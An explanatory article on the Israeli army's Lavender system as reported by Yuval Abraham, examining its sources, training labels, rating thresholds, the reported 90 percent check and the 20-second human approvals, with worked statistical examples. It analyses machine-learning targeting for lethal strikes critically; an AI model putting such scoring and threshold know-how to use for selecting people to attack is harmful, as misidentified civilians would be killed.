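# Yuval Abraham's account of how Israel's Lavender targeting system was built, trained and given a threshold

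## The April 2024 report and the evidence behind it

Lavender is an Israeli army computer system. Six of the army's intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that it rated almost every resident of the Gaza Strip from 1 to 100 by how likely the person was to be a militant. They said the ratings produced a list of up to 37,000 people whom the army might bomb, usually at home. Abraham published their accounts in April 2024, six months into the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. The army confirms that Lavender exists but calls it a database and denies that it predicts who is a militant. Much of what is publicly known about how the system learned and sorted people comes from Abraham's article.

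### The article and its sources

Abraham is an Israeli journalist and filmmaker in Jerusalem who has written for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call since 2019, at first mostly about the occupation of the West Bank, according to the magazine's podcast interview with him, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. He co-directed *No Other Land*, which won an Academy Award in 2025. The 2026 film he made with Rachel Szor includes interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's review, *NAZA*.

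+972 Magazine published Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) on 3 April 2024 in partnership with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. +972 is an independent nonprofit run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists. The Guardian had received the officers' accounts before publication and ran its own story, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), the same day. Both reports rest on the same interviews, so their agreement about Lavender is not independent confirmation.

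According to Abraham, all six officers served in the army during the war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets for assassination. He does not name them. He identifies five by letter, A. to E., and credits other statements to "a source" or "sources", so a reader cannot tell whether one of those statements comes from the sixth officer or from one of the five.

The technical account relies heavily on one source, B., a senior officer whom the army drafted immediately after 7 October and who used Lavender himself. He explains why the army wanted it, how long he spent checking each name and what happened when targets ran short. A. talks mainly about bombing homes, and C., D. and E. about munitions and the rules on civilian deaths. If B. was mistaken or exaggerated, much of the technical account would be unreliable.

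GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* reports that Abraham, speaking at a journalism festival in Perugia in 2025, divided his sources into whistleblowers who feel they took part in crimes and officers who see nothing wrong with what they did and simply talk. B. doesn't fit neatly into either group. He defended the statistical method and trusted it more than he would trust a soldier who had just lost a friend, but he gave the interview partly because he thought the killing would endanger Israelis in the long run. His admissions about the system's errors are somewhat more credible because he approved of the system.

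Abraham said in the podcast interview that when he has only testimony, with no documents, he wants at least three sources for a claim and often has four or five. The Lavender article, however, attributes some of its technical statements to a single source. Abraham explains in Nieman Reports' *‘A Unique Model of Journalism’* that outlets based in Israel must submit reporting on military and intelligence matters to a military censor, who can delete sentences or ban a whole article, and that they may not tell readers what the censor removed. An editor there said the censor banned about 1,600 articles in 2024 and made cuts to more than 6,000. The censor may therefore be responsible for gaps in the description of Lavender, and the censor's clearance does not confirm that a statement is true.

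### Why the army wanted the system

The army had used the term "human target" for a senior operative whom its International Law Department allowed it to kill at home even with civilians around. Before such an attack, an officer had to "incriminate" the man, which meant cross-checking the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, finding his address and contact details, and establishing when he was at home. People who had worked on targets in earlier wars told the Guardian separately that officers discussed each decision to incriminate someone and that a legal adviser then signed it off. Intelligence staff could do all this by hand because the list had only a few dozen names.

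After 7 October, the officers said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. American and Israeli estimates from before the war put the wing at roughly 25,000 to 30,000 people, so the potential list grew several hundredfold. (The IDF, as the army is known, told the Guardian that its legal policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war.)

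The army also did not know who most of the junior operatives were because, B. told +972 Magazine, it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Faster paperwork could not identify them, so the army had to infer membership from indirect signs, such as whom a person phoned. A machine-learning system can do this for a whole population at once. B. said that "once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy."

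Commanders were also demanding targets faster than officers could produce them. "They really shouted at us," B. recalled. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an essay hostile to the army's conduct of the war, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the fighting. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported strikes on 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Those totals cover places as well as people, so they are evidence of the demand for targets but not of how many came from Lavender.

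One of Abraham's sources linked that demand to the targeting of individuals. In a conversation Abraham recounts in the podcast, the source reasoned that rocket launchers, tunnels and ammunition stores yield a few hundred targets, whereas 40,000 suspected militants have 40,000 homes. An army that wants a very large number of targets will therefore look for people, since each person it marks also gives it a house to bomb.

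This explanation fits the army's use of Lavender after October 2023 better than it fits the system's origin. According to the article, the army developed Lavender to create human targets in this war, but officers had used its lists as an auxiliary tool before the army approved their automatic adoption, about two weeks into the fighting. Two older pieces of evidence also suggest an earlier origin. The commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, argued for a "target machine" in a 2021 book, and another officer of the unit lectured in early 2023 about a tool that the army had first used in Gaza in May 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The army probably had the method before the war and then applied it to a far larger class of people.

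### People and buildings

Lavender marks people, while a second system, The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), marks buildings and other structures. +972 and Local Call had reported on The Gospel in November 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, its targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

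The Gospel and Lavender are easiest to confuse when a family home is bombed. The Gospel marks the house itself as the target. Lavender marks a man, and his house is bombed because he lives there. Officers passed his name to tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when he went home. The Gospel can be wrong about how a building is used, while Lavender can be wrong about who a person is.

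Later writing is sometimes unclear about what Lavender does. The introduction to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the researchers Woodcock and Rehak (2026), credits Lavender with detecting vehicles and other objects in real time, which none of Abraham's officers described. In the interview itself, Woodcock says that Lavender calculates targets at an early stage of the process, and that other systems and units schedule and carry out the attacks.

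The army makes the same distinction between people and objects. In an explanation that it last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) writes that Habsora suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine, and that Lavender organises and connects data about operatives of armed groups. It denies that either tool selects targets, and its description of Lavender does not mention suggestions or ratings.

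### Ratings and thresholds in a spam filter

A spam filter sorts email in much the way the officers said Lavender sorted people, and the same terms apply to both. Its makers start with training data, which are messages that people have already labelled as spam or ordinary mail. From these the program learns which features (recorded characteristics such as an unknown sender or a link to a strange address) tend to go with spam.

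The filter then gives each new message a score. In *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from Google's machine-learning course, the score is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the message is spam. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a message goes to the spam folder. At a threshold of 0.5, messages that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go there, but at 0.95 only the second does.

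A legitimate message that lands in the spam folder is a false positive. Precision measures how much of the folder's contents belongs there:

Precision = spam in the folder ÷ everything in the folder

Precision differs from accuracy, which Google defines as the share of all messages, inside the folder and out, that the filter sorted correctly. The two can differ widely when spam is rare. In an invented inbox of 10,000 messages, 100 are spam. A filter that puts 100 messages in the folder, 90 of them spam, has a precision of 90 percent and an accuracy of 99.8 percent. The owner then lowers the threshold to catch more spam, and the folder now holds 98 spam messages and 102 legitimate ones. Accuracy drops only slightly, to just under 99 percent, but precision falls to 49 percent.

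According to the officers, Lavender was trained on records of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It scored people from 1 to 100, and those above the threshold became potential targets. A false positive was a person wrongly marked as a militant, and precision was the share of marked people who were militants. The comparison with a spam filter fails in one respect, because a filter of this sort learns from labelled examples of both spam and legitimate mail. According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the 2023 lecture used positive-unlabelled learning, which works from some confirmed cases and a large population whose status is unknown.

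### Which evidence supports which claim

The evidence for the technical claims varies in what it can prove. The officers spoke about Lavender itself, but nobody outside Abraham's circle can question them. The book is public and appeared under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." Five sources in Unit 8200 confirmed to Abraham that Y.S. was the unit's commander, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel. The book describes how an army could build a target machine but never mentions Lavender, so its examples of suspicious behaviour show what a senior officer thought such a machine should look for. The claim that Lavender raised people's ratings for those reasons is an inference from the resemblance between Lavender and the machine in the book.

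"Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool the army had already used, and Abraham obtained footage and slides. The Jerusalem Post reported the talk at the time, before the war and before anyone had written publicly about Lavender, and quoted the same steps of ranking results and determining thresholds. The lecture is therefore the best-documented evidence of the method, but it is less certain that the tool was Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

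The table follows the attributions in Abraham's article. Where it gives no number of officers, the article speaks only of "sources".

| Technical claim | Evidence | Is it about Lavender by name? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every resident of Gaza received a rating from 1 to 100 | Officers, number not given | Yes |
| The system learned the features of known militants and looked for them in the general population | Officers, number not given; Col. Yoav's lecture and slides describe the same method | Officers: yes. Lecture: no |
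| The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry | One source who worked with the data science team that trained the system | Yes |
| Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, raises a rating | The Unit 8200 commander's book, 2021 | No |
| Staff rank the results and set a threshold | Col. Yoav's lecture, 2023 | No |
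| A check of several hundred marked people found 90 percent accuracy | Officers, number not given; B. also cites the figure | Yes |
| The army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it lacked targets | B. | Yes |
| The system marked up to 37,000 people | Four sources; B. adds that this was the peak and that the number kept changing | Yes |

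## Training data and features

The sources told +972 Magazine that Lavender used its records of known operatives to learn which features were associated with being a militant. It then searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave a high rating to anyone who had several of them.

A feature is informative only if it is more common among militants than among everyone else, and even then it may be weak evidence by itself. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 percent of militants share a chat group with a known militant and 2 percent of other residents do. The feature is twenty times as common among militants. But if 30,000 of Gaza's residents are militants, 12,000 militants and about 45,000 other people have the feature, so roughly four in five people with it are not militants. Such a system therefore has to combine many features.

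Combining features helps less when they tend to occur together. A militant's brother may share a chat group with him, phone him every day and live at the same address, whether or not he fights himself. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes wrongly marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to known operatives.

Some of the other errors they described probably came from bad records rather than from anything the system had learned. Lavender marked residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once been his, so evidence that might be sound about the operative was attributed to someone else.

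The officers talked about communication patterns in general terms and did not list Lavender's features. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, writes that outsiders do not know exactly what data the system uses. The IDF says it generally identifies targets using satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, enemy documents and open sources, but it does not say which of these go into Lavender. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak gives a much longer list, including video surveillance, payments and family relations, and says that the system combines all of it. The officers' testimony does not confirm that list.

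### The "target machine" in the commander's book

The best-known examples of suspicious features come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200. Sariel writes about a "human bottleneck" that slows an army down because people have to both find new targets and approve them. He says an army cannot produce enough targets per day this way, however many staff it assigns to the work.

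His solution is a "target machine", and the book has a short guide to building one. According to +972 Magazine, Sariel writes that "hundreds and thousands" of features can raise a person's rating. His examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing mobile phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. He wants as much data of as many kinds as possible, including visual and cellular information, social media connections, information from the battlefield, phone contacts and photos. He says such a machine could let an army create tens of thousands of targets, while people would still decide whether to attack them.

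None of the officers Abraham interviewed confirmed that Lavender used any of these features. Sariel's staff are unlikely to have ignored his ideas entirely, but nobody has shown that a shared WhatsApp group raised anyone's rating in Lavender.

Sariel also writes that people choose the features at first, and that over time the machine begins to identify features on its own. An officer who chooses "changes phones often" can explain that militants try to avoid surveillance. A feature that the machine finds is a statistical regularity in the records, and may have no reason behind it that an officer could assess.

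Human Rights Watch objects that an algorithm developed Lavender's criteria, and probably overstates the problem in saying that they are technically impossible to scrutinise. With some kinds of model, engineers can see how much each feature added to a score, and nobody has published what kind of model Lavender is. The officers complained instead that the army did not require them to check why the machine had marked someone.

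Two of Sariel's example features, frequent changes of phone and of address, would also work badly in a war. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of Abraham's sources said. Frequent changes of address also became common after 13 October 2023, when the army told more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave within 24 hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of militants and 1 percent of other residents change phones often in peacetime, and that 60 and 50 percent do in wartime. The habit would go from 20 times as common among militants to only 1.2 times as common. A system that kept its peacetime weights would raise the ratings of about half the population. Engineers could prevent this by retraining the system on wartime data, but there is no public evidence on whether they did so with Lavender.

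### Col. Yoav's lecture

Unlike Sariel, Col. Yoav described a tool that the army had already used. In his February 2023 lecture, he said that it located "dangerous people" from a list of "previously incriminated people", according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. He said it did in seconds what had once taken weeks and hundreds of investigators.

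The Jerusalem Post quoted his description of the procedure. Staff start with "original subgroups" (presumably sets of known militants, such as the members of a rocket squad) and calculate their "close circle" of personal connections. They then calculate the relevant features, rank the results and determine thresholds. Finally, they use feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm.

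That last step can correct errors or entrench them. If officers investigate each name carefully, their verdicts give the system better examples to learn from. If they approve names with little checking and the system treats an approval as a confirmed case, a man it marked by mistake becomes one of its examples of a known militant. No source says whether Lavender used feedback in this way.

Andersin suggests that the army may be using facial recognition to supply data to these systems, partly because Yoav spoke of locating people from a list. Yoav's remark is weak support for this, because the steps he listed involve personal connections, and by "locating" dangerous people he could have meant finding out who they are.

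The army first used Yoav's tool in Gaza in May 2021, whereas Abraham reported that it developed Lavender for the war that began in October 2023. The IDF gives no starting date for Lavender. Yoav's tool seems to have been separate from the Gospel, which the IDF says was also first used operationally in 2021, because his tool found people and Israel Defense presented it as a new system alongside the Gospel.

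It is hard to tell from outside whether the army adapted the 2021 tool for the new war or built a second one by the same method. Yoav said his unit updated its systems 150 times during the ten days of fighting in 2021, so even a tool that the army never replaced could have changed a great deal by October 2023.

Even if the two were one system, success in 2021 would be weak evidence that Lavender worked in 2023. Yoav's examples of success were commanders of missile squads and a member of an anti-tank unit. He said new digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets in the whole operation. Lavender had to find tens of thousands of mostly junior men, about whom the army knew much less.

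Yoav's procedure may also have rated only people with some connection to known militants, since it started from their close circle, whereas Lavender, according to the officers, rated almost everyone.

### Learning from known militants and unknown people

Positive-unlabelled learning, the method that Human Rights Watch identifies in the lecture, suits the records that an intelligence agency holds. The agency has a list of people whom it believes to be militants, but it has no matching list of people whom it has confirmed to be civilians. Everyone else is "unlabelled", and some of the unlabelled people are militants whom the agency has not yet found. (Human Rights Watch calls the unlabelled data "negative", which is misleading, since the method exists because nobody knows which of those people are negative.)

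A program can still learn to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones. The computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to get from there to the probability that an agency actually wants. To have a label, a person must be a militant and the army must already know about him. If the army is equally likely to know about any militant, whatever his features, then:

Probability that a person is a militant = probability that such a person has a label ÷ *c*

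Here *c* is the share of all militants whom the army has already labelled. In an invented example, the army has labelled 3,000 of 30,000 militants, so *c* is 0.1. Two hundred people share a combination of features, and four of them, or 2 percent, are labelled. Dividing 2 percent by 0.1 gives 20 percent, so about 40 of the 200 are militants, including about 36 whom the army has not yet labelled.

The result depends on the known militants being a random sample of all militants, which in Gaza they almost certainly were not. The senior officer B. told +972 Magazine that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war. Suppose the army knows half of the commanders and one in twenty of the junior members, with an average of one in ten. Suppose also that 40 of every 100 people who behave like members of either group are militants. Among 100 people who behave like commanders, 20 have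 labels, so the formula divides 20 percent by 0.1 and gives an impossible probability of 200 percent. Among 100 people who behave like junior members, only two have labels, and the formula gives 20 percent, half the true figure.

An army that only wants to rank people can skip the division, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. The uneven sample still distorts the ranking. In the invented case, both groups are 40 percent militant, yet people in the first group score ten times as high as those in the second. A system that learned mainly from commanders would be poorly suited to finding the junior men the army wanted after 7 October. Engineers can correct for an uneven sample, but only if they know something about how it is uneven.

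Human Rights Watch concludes that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because so many data points are unconfirmed. The formula can still give sound estimates from unconfirmed cases when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions probably did not hold in Gaza, which is a stronger criticism of its use there.

The evidence that Lavender used this method is indirect. Human Rights Watch relies on the lecture and acknowledges that Yoav's tool may have been a different one with the same technology, but later in the same document it criticises Lavender's ratings as though the matter were settled. Rehak, who co-wrote the June 2026 paper *Automating civilian harm* with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, says without qualification in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. He cites journalists' work for the data that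 Israel holds on Gaza but gives no separate source for the method. The officers spoke of known operatives on one side and the general population on the other, which fits positive-unlabelled learning but would also fit a simpler classifier that treats everyone without a label as a civilian. Lavender therefore probably used positive-unlabelled learning, but no officer or document has confirmed it.

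### Who counted as a Hamas operative

Rehak says that the system starts from "a few actually confirmed cases of militants". But one of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender, told +972 Magazine that the team also used data on staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not regard these people as militants. It also bothered him that the team "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely" and included data on civil defence workers, whose service runs Gaza's fire and rescue crews.

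His objection applied whether or not these people were lawful targets. He argued that even someone who believes they deserve to be killed should expect a system trained on their communications to select more civilians by mistake when the army applies it to the general population. He said the effect of this decision was "dramatic" because the system ran automatically.

An invented example shows how the error spreads. Of 10,000 people whom the army has labelled as operatives, 9,000 are militants and 1,000 are civil defence workers. A certain phone pattern, perhaps a burst of short calls just after an explosion, occurs in 0.1 percent of militants and 5 percent of civil defence workers. Nine of the militants and 50 of the workers therefore have it:

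(9 + 50) ÷ 10,000 = 0.59 percent

With correct labels the figure would be 0.1 percent, so the pattern looks about six times as typical of an operative as it should. Suppose that 0.1 percent of Gaza's residents, about 2,300 people, also have the pattern. It would then be no more common among operatives than among anyone else and, if the labels were correct, would not affect ratings, but the mixed labels cause it to raise the rating of all 2,300. These people might include ambulance drivers, hospital staff and others who have to make calls after an explosion, and most of them would never have been in the training data.

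Positive-unlabelled learning does not protect against this, because it assumes that every labelled person is a militant. If some are not, the system estimates how closely someone resembles the people the army labels as militants.

Only one source described the contents of the training data, and he gave no numbers and did not say whether the army later removed the civil defence workers. If they made up 1 percent of the labelled cases instead of 10, the pattern in the example would look only about one and a half times as typical as it should. Other sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, and B. said that this happened when the army defined an operative more broadly. Their accounts are consistent with his but don't prove it, because even a system trained on perfect labels might confuse some civil defence workers with militants. Both groups belong to organisations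 under Hamas, so they may have contacts in common.

Nobody has explained why the team would have used such a loose definition. It may have been short of examples, because the army had few records of junior operatives, and employees of a ministry are easier to identify than members of a clandestine force. If the team did use that definition, Lavender learned from weaker labels than Yoav's tool, whose list consisted of people the army had already incriminated.

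A source who was critical of Lavender's accuracy doubted that a correct definition existed. "It's a vague boundary," he said of affiliation with Hamas. He asked whether an operative could be someone who draws no salary from the organisation but helps it "with all sorts of things", or a former member. The people who prepare training data have to answer yes or no in each case. The rating from 1 to 100 expresses how likely a person is to fall on the "yes" side of the line those people drew, not how involved the person is.

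The army's written rules are stricter than the usage the first source described. According to the IDF, a person is a lawful target if analysts identify him as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or if he directly participates in hostilities. Working for a ministry or a rescue crew meets neither test. Human Rights Watch warned that broad definitions could enter the training data. It noted that in the West Bank the army has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. It had no evidence that this had happened with Lavender, but the source's testimony suggests that something similar did. The effects of a loose definition can also be hard to detect, because an officer who counts civil defence workers as operatives will record a marked rescue worker as a correct result.

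## The rating, the threshold and the 90 percent check

Someone in the army had to decide how high a rating had to be to put a person on a list. If Lavender gave one man 83 and another 61, that decision determined whether the army treated both as militants, only the first, or neither. RUSI, describing such models in general, says they give a likelihood that someone is a militant instead of a yes or a no, and that the army probably has a threshold at which it considers a strike warranted. Unless the likelihood is close to 100 percent, it says, analysts should look for corroboration, such as phone signals or human sources.

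Nobody has published the threshold that the army used for Lavender. Abraham called it arbitrary on +972 Magazine's podcast and said the army regarded everyone above it "statistically" as a member of a military wing. It is also unclear whether a rating of 80 meant an 80 percent chance that the person was a militant, or only that he resembled known militants more closely than someone rated 70 did.

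Even if the ratings were true probabilities, the threshold would not give the list's error rate. Suppose the army marks everyone rated 80 or higher. Some of those people have ratings of 99, so 90 percent of the people on the list might be militants, but only 80 percent of those rated 80 would be. Each time the army lowers the threshold, it adds people less likely to be militants than anyone already on the list.

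### Lowering the threshold

The senior officer B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said commanders were pressing for more names and officers finished the ones they had very quickly. The magazine added the words linking his remark to Lavender's ratings in square brackets, but it then reports his explanation that a lower rating threshold made the system mark more people. He is the only source for the practice. The Guardian quotes his complaint about pressure but not his remark about the threshold.

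B. said the army wanted a certain number of targets, and officers lowered the threshold until they had them. Under that practice, the error rate depends on how many bombs the air force is ready to drop that day. An army could instead decide what share of mistakes it will accept, set the threshold to match, and attack however many people that yields.

Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, writes that officers were responsible for setting the threshold but does not say how senior they were. Another of Abraham's sources described making a similar decision at the next stage. He said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the programs that tracked targets to their homes, "totally of my own accord". He said that high-ranking officers did not make such decisions.

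### The list of 37,000

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said the number "changed all the time" because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army used a broader definition, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". B. thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

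His "bar" could be the definition of an operative or the rating threshold. Lowering the threshold would include more people without changing anyone's rating, while broadening the definition would change the ratings because the system would be searching for something different. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 also refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters during the first weeks of the war, which would have changed the ratings too.

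Either change could have put police officers and rescue workers on the list, as could the mislabelled training data that another source described. Suppose the training data contains only real militants. A civil defence worker whose phone habits resemble theirs might have a rating of 65, and the army would mark him only after lowering the threshold to 60. If the training data includes civil defence workers, the same man might have a rating of 90 and be on the list from the start. Restoring the old threshold would remove him in the first case but not in the second. B. said that these people appeared at certain times, which fits a temporary change of definition or threshold better than a permanent fault in the training data, though both problems may have existed at once.

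The figure of 37,000 counts the people Lavender marked. The army must have killed far fewer of them, at least in the early weeks, because Gaza's Health Ministry counted about 15,000 Palestinian deaths of all kinds in the first six weeks, less than half that figure. The officer C. said that if an attack fell through, "you have another 36,000 waiting". B. said "we took out thousands of people".

The officers also disagreed about how long the army targeted the people on the list. One said the tracking programs at first covered only several thousand people, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. A few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, "it was everyone", tens of thousands of people. But E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. If E. was right, the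 bombing was ending at about the time the army approved Lavender's automatic use. Abraham sided with the longer account in CBC Radio's *Israel accused of using AI to choose Gaza targets* (2024), where he said the army used Lavender intensively for about the first two months.

Strikes on people from the list did not always kill them. Abraham's article describes several cases in which the army bombed a house when the target was not inside. Abraham and Szor wrote in their September 2026 introduction to their film that this happened in many cases. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 37,000 the army attacked or how many it killed.

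### What the check measured

According to +972 Magazine, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had first checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked, and concluded that it had marked 90 percent of them correctly. Abraham told CBC Radio that he did not know the exact size of the sample and that "several hundred" came from one source. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 both developed the system and did the checking.

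Both reports call the result "accuracy", but the sample consisted of people whom Lavender had marked, so the check measured precision, the share of marked people who were correctly identified. If 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are militants, a system that marked nobody would classify 98.7 percent of residents correctly, so an accuracy of 90 percent would be very poor.

Precision also says nothing about the militants whom the system missed. A list of 1,000 people that includes 900 militants has a precision of 90 percent, and so does a list of 37,000 that includes 33,300. If there are 30,000 militants, the shorter list misses 97 percent of them. (The longer one contains more militants than exist, a difficulty that also affects the real list.)

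Applied to the peak list, the reported figure gives:

10 percent of 37,000 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

A random sample would leave some uncertainty even if the officers judged every case correctly. Assume that they checked 300 people. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The error rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. A sample of 900 would narrow the range to about 3,000 to 4,400.

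Later writers often repeat the 10 percent without saying what it is a percentage of. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among Lavender's features. A reader could take this to mean that the system is wrong about one in ten of the people it rates. If 30,000 residents are militants, about 2.27 million are not. The 3,700 people wrongly marked are about 0.16 percent of those non-militants, whereas a tenth would be about 227,000.

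### Who counted as correct

Abraham has described the result in three ways. His article first says that Lavender was 90 percent accurate in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", and later says that the other 10 percent "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". On CBC Radio, he said that one in ten was a civilian.

A policeman employed by Hamas's government is affiliated with Hamas but is not in its military wing. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers checked 300 people and found 270 affiliated with Hamas, of whom 30 were police or civil defence workers. The system's precision would be 90 percent if everyone affiliated with Hamas counted as a correct result, but 80 percent if only members of the military wing did. If the officers used the same loose definition as the people who prepared the training data, their check could not have exposed the problem.

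It is also unclear what evidence the officers checked the names against. The army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so it presumably had no earlier files on many of these men. If the officers relied on the same intercepted calls and phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. No source says how they counted men they could not classify. The margin of error above accounts only for chance in which names were sampled, not for any of these problems.

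### Why 90 percent may not apply to 37,000

The officers took their sample at one threshold, and no source gives the number of people above it at the time. If the army later lowered the threshold to reach 37,000, the 90 percent figure would apply to only part of the list. In a hypothetical case, the system marks 20,000 people at the original threshold, of whom 90 percent are militants. Lowering the threshold adds another 17,000, of whom 60 percent are militants, so militants make up about 76 percent of the full list.

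| | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90 percent |
| Added by lowering it | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60 percent |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76 percent |

The number of errors more than quadruples, although the list less than doubles in length. An officer who still relied on the original check would expect 3,700 errors on the full list, less than half the actual number.

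Pre-war estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, which is another reason to doubt that precision was still 90 percent at the peak. Even if Lavender had found all 30,000, they would make up only 81 percent of a list of 37,000. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also meant to find, would raise that share. The estimates may have been too low, as Abraham told CBC Radio that Hamas's military wing had 30,000 to 40,000 members. But even with 40,000 members, a precision of 90 percent would mean that Lavender had found more than four in five of them, most of them men whom the army had barely tracked. More probably, precision was below 90 percent at the peak, or the officers counted many people outside the military wings as correct.

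Repeating the check after each change to the threshold or the definition would have shown whether the 90 percent figure still held. This would have taken little work, since a few hundred names are enough for a rough answer. Abraham's article refers once to "internal checks" in the plural but describes only one.

### The kinds of error

Better training data or more informative features could have reduced some of the mistakes the officers described, such as marking police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's. A system trained on correctly labelled rescue workers might distinguish their calls from a militant's. Relatives are harder to distinguish, because a brother shares much of a militant's social life, but evidence specific to military activity could still separate some of them.

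A better classifier could not fix the errors caused by shared names or by phones that changed hands, because the mistake happens before the classifier sees the data. If the army's records attribute a militant's calls to the wrong man, even a perfect classifier will correctly classify the calls as a militant's and give the wrong man a high rating. Preventing this requires better evidence of who is holding the phone. Human Rights Watch argues that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, particularly in a war, when people may change numbers or devices in an emergency. One of Abraham's sources likewise said that no automatic mechanism could match numbers to people with complete reliability, because Palestinians lose their phones or give them to a friend or a wife.

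According to B., "most of the mistakes caused by Lavender" happened when a militant gave his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home with his family. If he was right, improving the algorithm would have prevented only a minority of the errors.

Phones that changed hands could also have caused errors that the sample check did not count. Suppose Lavender correctly marks a militant, officers confirm his name, and a week later he gives his phone to his brother. The tracking program may then follow the brother home, and the army would bomb his house even though the check had recorded a correct result. Such errors probably became more common as the war went on and more people lost or exchanged their phones.

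### The 20-second check

After the army approved automatic use, the sources said, officers no longer had to examine why Lavender had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, they only had to make sure that the target was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a marked woman was probably a mistake. (The army says that an analyst independently examines every target.)

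B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He felt that he contributed nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval". He said it did not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. Officers had checked more thoroughly until they came to believe that the system was usually right. This check was still followed by an assessment of how many civilians the strike would kill. At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or three seven-hour days for ten officers.

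This check could detect that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. It also could not detect that Lavender had wrongly marked a policeman, a militant's male relative or a man with the same name as a militant. It did not screen for age. One source said that Lavender marked some minors, because being over 17 was normal for an operative "but that was not a condition".

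The 20-second figure is less well supported than its fame suggests. +972 Magazine attributes both the figure and the remark that "the machine did it coldly" to B., whereas The Guardian attributes the figure to "another Lavender user". Abraham told CBC Radio that it came from one source. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article on AI and the laws of war, that some soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target. But B. said that he spent 20 seconds and did not mention a time limit.

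Shoker and Dorsey also argue that militaries should test a system as people use it, including the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. Their argument mainly concerns language models, but it applies well to Lavender. The sample check tested the machine's list under careful human review, and the army then used the result as a reason to drop careful review.

### The officers' defence

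Some officers thought it was reasonable to rely on the statistics. "Mistakes were treated statistically," said one who had used Lavender. The army had no zero-error policy. Because of the scale, officers went ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular person, as long as it was right often enough overall. Another officer said checking a name carefully was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said, and he accepted that the army would sometimes attack civilians by mistake.

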